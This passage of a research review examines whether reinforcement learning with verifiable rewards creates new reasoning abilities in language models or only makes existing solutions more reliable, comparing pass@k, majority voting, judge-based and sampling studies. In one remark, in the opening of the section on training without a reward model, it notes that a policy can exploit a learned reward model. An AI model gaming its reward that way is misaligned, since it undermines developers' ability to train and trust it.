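| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

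The trained model is twice as good as the base model with one sample but about half as good with 64. A run in *Steepest Paths First* (2026) showed a similar reversal. After training on majority-vote rewards, the model scored 16.9 points higher than the base model with one sample but 4.9 points lower with 32.

A fall in pass@64 does not prove that the model has lost a solution for good. If the second problem's probability had dropped to 0.001 instead of 0, pass@64 would be 53%, but pass@1,024 would be 82%. A rise can also come from a solution the model could already write. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50, that problem's pass@64 rises from 0.6% to 73%. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) count such cases as an expansion of what the model can do whenever the correct answer's probability rises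 above 1/k.

In effect, pass@k counts the problems the model solves more often than about once in k attempts. DeepSeekMath's flat curve means that this count hardly changed, though some problems may have become solvable while a similar number stopped being solvable.

### Why majority voting can improve on its own

A modest shift in probability can raise maj@k while pass@k stays near 100%. Suppose a model gives the right answer 35% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, with the rest spread over many other answers. The right answer wins a 64-sample vote about 18% of the time. If training swaps the two probabilities, the right answer wins about 82% of the time.

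*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable final answer. The speed depends on the gap in probability between the top two answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) roughly estimates that a vote may need up to 4/(gap)² samples to identify the leader with 95% confidence, which is 400 samples for a gap of 10 percentage points. Maj@k therefore levels off, while pass@k keeps rising because it counts rare correct answers even when they don't change the winner.

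Pure sharpening helps a vote over a few samples pick the model's most likely answer, but it never changes which answer that is. So if DeepSeekMath's gain in maj@k would have persisted with many more samples, the most likely answer must have changed from wrong to right on some problems, and "stabilising the distribution" understates that change.

### Lucky guesses

A model that gets a problem right once in a thousand tries has a 64% chance of getting it right at least once in 1,024 samples. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would also score about 64% on pass@1,024.

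The answers to some tests are even easier to guess. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem within 8,192 samples, but random guessing among the 30 answers would solve a given problem within 64 tries 89% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons because their answers are also easy to guess.

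In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem. For Pythia-160M, a tiny language model, the share of MATH problems with at least one correct answer rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. The same model solved no competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suggest that the Pythia models had seen too little code. A short numerical answer is also much easier to guess than a working program, so part of the 57% is probably luck.

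Some rare successes come from sound reasoning rather than guessing. The same researchers read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had reached the listed answer to a GSM8K problem, and judged the reasoning sound in 96. Even on the five problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound and only one was flawed. The other three were for a problem whose listed answer was wrong. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so the weaker model scored higher on pass@k for that problem because its mistake matched the key. This check covers only grade-school problems with moderately rare successes, so it can't show how often a one-in-a-thousand success is sound.

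One response is to keep k small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32. Dragoi and colleagues instead propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the two-problem example, training raises Cover@0.8 from 0 to 50%, leaves Cover@0.2 at 50%, and lowers Cover@0.01 from 100% to 50%.

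Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

Pass@1 gives every success-rate threshold equal weight. Pass@64 puts half its weight on thresholds below 1.1%, so it depends mostly on whether a model can solve a problem at all and very little on how reliably it does so. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a 20% success rate on 14.9% of unfamiliar problems from the same benchmark family, but an 80% success rate on only 1.1%. After GRPO, these figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%.

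### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A worked solution can still reach the right answer by mistake, for example when two errors cancel out. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@k, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the same estimator, but c counts only solutions with both a correct answer and reasoning that a judge approves. The judge was an eight-billion-parameter language model that checked each solution several times.

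On AIME problems, a base model caught up with its trained version under pass@k as k grew, but under the stricter CoT-Pass@k, the trained version stayed ahead up to k = 1,024. Wen and colleagues also read many of the base model's solutions themselves and found correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning.

But the measure is only as good as its judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions, damaged them in controlled ways, and recorded how often three judges still approved:

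| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning made no measurable difference. The two larger judges mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, and they were more lenient towards a wrong answer if it appeared consistently. Wen's judge approved most wrong answers.

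One altered number in a long solution is a mild flaw, which a lenient grader might treat as a slip. The judges evidently do distinguish between some solutions, because Qwen3.6 approved only 62% of the correct-answer solutions by older Qwen2.5 models, against 95% for newer models. CoT-Pass@k may therefore catch solutions whose reasoning plainly fails to support the answer, which could explain part of the gap that Wen and colleagues saw. But a judge's approval does not establish that the reasoning is sound. CoT-Pass@k also adds little with newer models, for which Pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 19.7 points for the older ones.

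### Temperature, token limits and prompts

Pass@k depends on both the model and its sampling settings. For one model that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps only when there are many attempts.

Shao and colleagues sampled both of their models at a temperature of 0.7. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's output less random, so two models sampled at the same temperature can differ in variety. In one comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a trained model at 0.9 matched the randomness of its base model at 0.6. Using the same temperature for both models may therefore understate what the trained model could find in many attempts.

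Temperature sometimes has only a modest effect on the trained model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) measured a trained model's pass@256 on 120 AIME problems as 58.3%, 61.4% and 59.1% at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. But *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that pooling samples from several temperatures let a base model catch up with its trained version, which it never did at a single temperature, so sampling at one temperature had understated what the base model could produce.

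Limits on answer length can matter far more. Taşaltı and colleagues gave two Qwen3.5 models 30 AIME problems and cut off each attempt at 16,384 tokens. Between 84% and 90% of attempts hit the limit, and pass@64 was 40.0%. When the limit was four times as high, the same models' pass@64 was 96.7%. If reinforcement learning makes answers longer, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, a tight limit will hide some of the improvement. The prompt matters too. The Qwen base models, for example, scored poorly in an unfamiliar chat format.

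### Benchmarks that are too small or too easy

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports spreads of about 3 to 8 points either way for small reasoning models on AIME 2024, compared with 0.1 to 1.9 on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can lead to different conclusions.

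Drawing more samples per problem reduces the noise from sampling, but not the uncertainty from having few problems. If a model can solve about half of all problems of a certain kind, the share it solves in a random set of 30 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same 30 problems helps, but which one scores higher may still depend on two or three of them.

Easy benchmarks have the opposite problem, because pass@k is already so high that it can barely rise. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary 2024 chat model, reached 82.9% on MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. This is why Wen and colleagues saw little difference between base and trained models on MATH-500, even with their stricter measure. DeepSeekMath already solved 82.9% of GSM8K with a single sample before reinforcement learning, so its pass@k there was probably near the maximum. An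 unchanged pass@k on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that the model's ability did not improve. MATH left more room for improvement, since the model started at 46.8% there.

### Two meanings of ability

Behind the dispute over the measure are two views of what a model is able to do.

On one view, a model has an ability if it can produce a right answer at all. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls a reasoning model "a distribution over possible attempts" and considers whether the model can still produce a correct one. Since every answer has some chance of being sampled, researchers who hold this view have to limit the number of attempts to some k, and their conclusion depends on the k they choose.

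On the other view, ability is what a model can do reliably at a cost someone would pay. A model that is right one time in 20 needs an average of 20 attempts to produce one correct answer, and someone then has to identify which answer is correct.

Much of the practical benefit of repeated sampling depends on recognizing the correct answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% with the best of three methods for choosing an answer without the answer key. The three methods included majority voting and a reward model. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found a smaller gap with 16 samples per question. The majority vote was correct on 78.4% of questions, and at least one sample was correct on 87.7%.

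An automatic checker, though, can pick out a correct answer even when the model rarely produces one. Brown and colleagues used an open programming model to repair faults in real software, with the projects' own tests as the checker. The model repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. Five attempts by this model repaired more faults than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, at about a fifth of the price.

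DeepSeekMath's accuracy on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, so it became more able for a student who asks a question once, but it may have gained nothing for a system that can check thousands of attempts. Pass@k is also the more relevant measure for further reinforcement learning, which can only reward correct answers that appear in the samples.

### How reliability becomes reach

The two views are harder to tell apart when a task has many steps. If every step must succeed and each succeeds with probability p, a task of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. From this, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives that the longest task a model finishes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

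| Success per step | 20-step task | 100-step task | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising accuracy on one step from 90% to 99% looks like pure sharpening, because pass@64 for that step is essentially 100% before and after. But on the 100-step task, pass@64 rises from 0.2% to nearly 100%. By the pass@k standard, the model has gained an ability, even though training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do. This kind of gain could not have shown up on DeepSeekMath's short school problems.

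Sharpening can also leave a model unable to complete long tasks. Suppose a task requires solving both problems in the two-problem example. The untrained model succeeds 2% of the time, so it would probably complete the task within 64 attempts. The trained model never would, because it can no longer solve one of the problems.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required almost no planning, which was to look up numbers in a supplied list and keep a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made the models more likely to make new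 ones. Avoiding an error therefore also helps with later steps, so improving reliability can help more than the formula predicts.

Models trained to reason at length were not affected by their earlier mistakes in this way. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete even four steps in one turn, whereas DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, completed more than 100. Some of that difference comes from writing out the intermediate totals, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of it.

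## Does reinforcement learning with correct rewards create abilities or concentrate existing ones?

An answer key is as reliable on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. If a policy trained with one gets better at answering in a single attempt but no better over many attempts, then poor generalisation by the reward model can't be the only cause of the same pattern in DeepSeekMath. Training with an answer key is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and researchers have run this control many times. It still rewards correct answers reached by bad reasoning, but there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit.

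### The same pattern without a reward model

Yue, Chen and colleagues published one of the broadest comparisons, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in April 2025. The mathematics models they tested included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. Other groups had trained these with GRPO directly from the base models, so instruction tuning did not complicate the comparison as it had in DeepSeekMath. The researchers also tested models for programming and for geometry problems with diagrams.

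With one sample per problem, the trained models were ahead, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. On AIME 2024, a trained model lost its initial lead of nearly 30 points.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 new problems from the same collection:

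| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled single-answer accuracy and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8 points, or about seven of the 821 problems. Three of the five other algorithms ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 of 69.1% on the new problems, and all six runs ended slightly above its pass@256 on MATH-500. The clearest narrowing came later. By step 450, with 128 problems per step, the policy had trained on each problem about 29 times. Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on new ones. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repeating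 a small training set, but the experiment didn't vary the set's size.

The base and trained models solved mostly the same problems. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On about 50 programming problems, where lucky guesses are unlikely, the base model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

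As further evidence, Yue and colleagues measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers to two AIME problems. It was low, so they concluded that the base model could already have produced those answers. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can be low even if a few tokens are very unlikely. If 40 tokens in a 1,000-token answer were each ten times less likely, the perplexity would rise by only about 10%.

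The comparison with distillation is more persuasive. In distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every number of samples, while a version trained by reinforcement learning did not. Pass@k at large k can therefore detect when training expands a model's range of solutions.

Training settings also affected pass@128. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the base model. In a shorter run, sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 improved pass@128 slightly.

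A flat pass@k curve like DeepSeekMath's can therefore occur even with an exact checker. This removes the main reason to attribute that curve to the reward model, though it doesn't show that DeepSeekMath's reward model was good.

### Can sampling reproduce the gain?

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, sampling from a sharpened base model should work about as well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this without any training. Its method, power sampling, is designed to draw a complete answer y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p is the base model's distribution and α is 4.

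Lowering the temperature is a cruder form of sharpening because it acts on one token at a time. Suppose the base model gives probability 0.4 to one answer that begins with opening A, and 0.2 to each of three answers that begin with opening B. With α = 2, lowering the temperature weights A by 0.4² and B by 0.6², so B is chosen 69% of the time. Power sampling weights A by 0.4² and B by 3 × 0.2², so A is chosen 57% of the time. Power sampling can therefore favor an opening that is less likely under the base model if it leads to a more likely complete answer.

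Summing p(y)^α over every possible answer is infeasible, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard statistical method. The model extends its answer by a block of up to 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the answer so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours higher probability under the base model. It does this ten times per block. For answers of typical length on MATH-500, the model generates about nine times as many tokens as usual.

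The GRPO models in the comparison learned from MATH problems. HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
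| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500. It also kept the base model's variety. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's at every k above 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

The results for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, are weaker evidence, because GRPO barely improved it on mathematics and made it worse at programming, so that run is not difficult to beat. Qwen2.5 had also seen many MATH-500 problems during its original training, and sharpening may help a model recall solutions it has memorised.

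A year later, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) repeated the test with newer models and harder problems. On MATH-500, across two Qwen3 models and a Llama model, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, power sampling beat ordinary sampling but only roughly matched always taking the most likely token.

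The choice of baseline explains only part of the disagreement on MATH-500. The later study's ordinary samples used a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution somewhat. But when gains are measured from Karan and Du's low-temperature results, power sampling still recovered 61% and 70% of GRPO's gain for their two Qwen models.

The failure on AIME could mean that hard problems need something other than sharpening, or that the algorithm didn't reach the sharpened distribution. AIME answers are long, and Karan and Du warn that this kind of sampling can need exponentially many steps for long sequences. With power sampling, the share of AIME attempts that ended without an answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more attempts got stuck in repetition. The experiment therefore shows that this method can't replace reinforcement learning on hard problems, but reinforcement learning could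 still work by sharpening.

### Which decisions does training change?

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* also looked for the source of the gain by replacing individual tokens in a base model's answers with tokens from its trained counterpart. The main pair was Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained by GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At every position, the experiment compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If they matched, it sampled the next token from the base model as usual. If they differed, it used the trained model's most likely token.

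The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, and borrowing at those positions recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-answer accuracy on 120 AIME problems. But an average answer had 6,217 tokens, so it still contained roughly 250 borrowed ones, and each affected everything the base model wrote afterwards.

Further tests separated some possible causes:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
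| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

Starting with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, gave 35% of the gain alone. This part looks like pure elicitation, since one word can't teach mathematics. The later choices contributed more. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Only a small share were words such as "Wait", which often introduce a check. Inserting "Wait" by rule more than halved accuracy, so the benefit seems to depend on pausing at the right moment.

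Sharpening complete answers can favour an opening that isn't the base model's most likely next step, as the example with openings A and B shows. So although the trained model's preferred token differs from the base model's at these positions, a sharpened base model might make the same choices.

At 256 samples per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. A mixture that picked one of the two models for each whole answer solved 61.5%, so combining their separate solutions doesn't account for the hybrid's score. Training appears to have taught the model some useful decisions while also making its answers less varied. Pass@k for the trained model measures only the net effect, so its near-tie with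 the base model doesn't establish that training added nothing to the model's range.

### Looking inside a small model

Measured accuracy can also improve because the model puts its answer in the format the grader requires. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, separated this effect from better reasoning. They mostly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and graded each answer twice. The strict grade required the right number in the right format, as the training reward did, while the lenient grade required only the right number.

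To see what changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from all stages of the model's training so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. Reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

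Artificially adding the strengthened features to the base model raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Lenient accuracy rose much less, from 27.5% to 33.3%, with wide margins of error. Most of the early gain therefore came from better presentation. After another 2,000 training steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% for the base model in that comparison, which suggests that reasoning also improved modestly.

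Removing a set of arithmetic features from the trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. These features thus seem to need continued support as the model writes its answer, which adding a constant amount can't provide. These causal tests were inconclusive on the 3B and 7B models.

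In a separate test, Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards, and sampled the base model on each:

| Samples | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model could already solve all 29 problems. This is strong evidence that training made existing solutions more reliable in this case, but we can infer little from it about harder problems. "Wrong before training" meant that the model's single most predictable answer was wrong. When sampled, the base model still solved these problems almost a quarter of the time, so few of them could have counted as newly solvable.

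Worked examples in the prompt also show how the answer depends on difficulty. On GSM8K, they raised a base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%.

### From no successes to nearly perfect

To show that reinforcement learning has created an ability, researchers need a task that the starting model almost never solves and whose solutions are not in its training data. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such tasks for a benchmark called DELTA. One group is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 video game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either. In the main set, called HAS,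 the program must accept a tape only if it contains a certain pattern of colours.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. These 12,800 failures make an average success rate above about 1 in 4,000 unlikely, but they don't prove that the rate was zero.

GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward got nowhere, because a group of answers that all score zero produces no update. Sun and colleagues therefore trained in two stages:

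1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. The average score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no fully correct programs.
2. The reward became pass or fail again. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate suddenly climbed to almost 100%.

The trained model solved the whole test set. Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a term for sudden success after a long period of little visible progress.

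The first stage gave the model information about which failures were better than others, without ever showing it a correct program. This raised the model's success rate from practically zero to a low level. Each step sampled 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.1% would supply roughly one correct program per step, enough for the second stage to reinforce.

Partial credit was an imperfect proxy. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test in which rejection is correct. This may be why the first stage levelled off and the switch to the true reward was necessary.

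Partial credit didn't always work: on a harder set, PREPEND, the average score rose slightly but the rate of full success stayed at zero. Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were related to the target. Practice on recognising another kind of pattern led to near-complete success on HAS, while practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated colours as binary numbers did not.

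HAS is a clear counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning never extends what a model can do in practice. The model probably did not invent every part of the solution, since its earlier training would have included programming and pattern matching, and the prompt explained the new language. But it went from failing in thousands of attempts to succeeding almost every time, which is a new ability by either measure, reach or reliability.

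The result also suggests a use for learned reward models. Test cases make it easy to give partial credit, but most mathematics problems have no equivalent. A reward model might provide that credit if it could accurately rank failed attempts on unfamiliar problems. This fits the optimistic part of the DeepSeekMath conjecture, though Sun and colleagues did not test it with a learned reward model.

### Combining skills the model already has

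A new ability may be a new combination of old skills. Sun and colleagues tested this by training the same 4B model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Each training task involved one complication, such as gravity, a moving container or several balls. Before training, the model almost never succeeded when a task combined two of them. Afterwards, it solved 60% to 70% of the tasks for several combinations it had not practised.

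The model solved 50% to 75% of slightly harder versions of the training tasks, but less than 10% of the hardest ones. Its success rate stayed near zero on tasks with a different kind of motion, such as starting positions that make a ball repeat the same path forever. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easy to combine because the model can join two pieces of code without inventing a new method.

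In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew everything the models had seen. The tasks used two operations on strings. One replaced each character according to a fixed table, and the other moved the first character to the end. In the composition test, the familiar tasks repeated one operation twice, and the unfamiliar ones used both. GRPO improved performance on unfamiliar tasks only when they overlapped substantially with what the model had learned in pretraining. Adding more examples of the unfamiliar tasks to the pretraining data increased GRPO's gains until performance approached its maximum.

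These findings are compatible. A 4B model trained on a large share of the internet has many more skills to combine than a four-layer network trained only on string puzzles. Ni and colleagues also used only 1,000 examples for GRPO, while Sun and colleagues used 6,000 for the bouncing-ball tasks.

Ni and colleagues also apply the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy to pass-or-fail rewards. With β = 0.5, accuracy on a question that the base model answers correctly 27% of the time rises to 73%, but accuracy on one it answers correctly 1% of the time rises only to 7%. Training therefore helps most on hard questions that the base model still gets right fairly often. This limit on improvement doesn't apply to runs without a KL penalty, such as most of those by Yue and colleagues.

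### Does longer training widen the range?

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies finding no new abilities stopped training too early, often after a few hundred steps. Its method, prolonged reinforcement learning, periodically resets the reference model. According to Sun and colleagues, the clearest expansion of abilities was on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the base model did poorly.

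That seems at odds with *The Invisible Leash?*, which found that ProRL's models lost more solvable questions than they gained. Both findings can be true, since a model can get better at puzzles and lose problems it used to solve occasionally. But they conflict on whether long training widens the overall range of problems a model can solve.

Yao and colleagues, in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that training first narrows the range and later widens it. In their theory, the average push on an option v is proportional to

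π(v) × ( r(v) − average reward )

where π(v) is the option's current probability. (This is a simplified form of their result.) An option might be the first step of a solution, with r(v) as the average reward after taking it. Suppose one method works 80% of the time and the policy chooses it half the time. A better method always works but has a probability of 1%, and the remaining options always fail. The average reward is 0.41, so the common method gets a push of 0.5 × 0.39 and the better one gets 0.01 × 0.59. The common method is pushed about 33 times as hard.

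As the failing options disappear, the average reward approaches 0.8. The common method now earns slightly less than average, so training makes it less likely. The better method still earns more than average and begins to replace it. A run that ends before this point would show only narrowing.

The second stage requires the rare method to earn a higher reward than the common one. If both always lead to correct answers, a pass-or-fail reward gives them the same score and doesn't favour the rare one. The policy must also sample the rare method often enough before that method's probability falls too low. A long run can therefore widen the policy's range, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

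The experiments give the theory only partial support. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, with standard GRPO and with a variant that learned only from below-average answers. Under standard GRPO, the variety of the model's output fell sharply. Under the variant, it fell and then rose above its starting level. These are the results at 256 samples:

| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | Variant |
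|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 100% | 90.6% | 100% |

GRPO leads by only two problems on AIME 2024, and the variant leads by only six on AIME 2025. Lucky guesses inflate the scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The variant's results suggest that the training algorithm matters as well as the number of steps. They don't show that the range of problems a model can solve first narrows and then widens, because that would require measuring pass@k at successive stages of one run.

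### Which results conflict?

The four studies below measured what happened over many attempts, and their training runs are similar enough to compare:

| Study | Model size | Training | Reward | Solved before, in many attempts | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7B | 450 steps, mathematics | Pass or fail | 69% | 64% |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 4B | 460 steps, mathematics | Pass or fail | 62% | 61% |
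| Yao and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 7B | 7,500 mathematics problems | Pass or fail | 47% | 47% |
| Sun and colleagues, HAS | 4B | Over 450 steps, new programming language | Partial credit, then pass or fail | 0% | 100% |

Model size doesn't explain the difference, since 4B models appear on both sides. The number of steps doesn't explain it either, since it was similar in three of the runs. The programming puzzles differ from the mathematics benchmarks in their novelty and their reward. Many of the mathematics problems were already solvable with enough attempts, so GRPO could raise the model's score by making those solutions more common, and the reward did little to encourage new ones. On HAS, the model had no existing solution to make more common. Pass-or-fail training failed on the same puzzles with the same model, so partial credit made the difference there, though it wasn't enough on PREPEND.

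Most of the factual findings are therefore compatible, but the broad conclusions that some researchers drew from them conflict. Yue and colleagues' results support the claim that several common training runs mostly concentrated existing solutions, but not the more general claim that a base model's abilities set a permanent limit. Sun and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning sometimes concentrates existing abilities and sometimes creates new ones, depending on the task, reward and training method.

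A few disagreements remain. Yue and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually overtook a trained version on AIME 2024, but Yao and colleagues' GRPO model was still ahead at 256 samples. Noise, different training runs, or Yue and colleagues' larger number of samples may explain this difference. Karan and Du recovered most of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 with power sampling, while the later study recovered about a quarter or less. This disagreement is harder to explain because the models, baselines and length limits all differed.

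### How far do small experiments apply to large-scale training?

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. The controlled runs typically used thousands of problems and hundreds of training steps. Leading companies train larger models on many more kinds of task. Outsiders usually can't measure what reinforcement learning added to a closed model, because they don't have access to the version from just before that training.

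One 4B model that learns a previously unsolved set of puzzles is enough to refute the claim that reinforcement learning never extends a model's range. But failures in small runs, however many, can't show that a larger run with better exploration would fail too. Yue and colleagues themselves leave open whether scaling up would let trained models surpass their base models at large k. They suggest that agents that interact with an environment over many turns could gain experience that a single answer and a single reward don't provide.

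With larger models, reinforcement learning could concentrate more existing abilities or create more new ones. A larger model starts with more solutions it can already produce, so more of the early gain may come from producing them more often. It also has more skills to combine and a better chance of finding a first correct answer to a hard problem, which gives reinforcement learning something new to reinforce.

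The choice of starting model can also be misleading. Some of the models that Yue and colleagues tested had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before their own reinforcement learning began. R1's abilities came partly from reinforcement learning, so a comparison that starts from such a model counts some of the earlier gains from reinforcement learning as abilities of the base model. To measure reinforcement learning's total contribution, a laboratory would have to compare the original pretrained model with the final one, using tasks written after pretraining and a matched control without reinforcement learning.

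## Does training on human preferences make answers better or only better liked?

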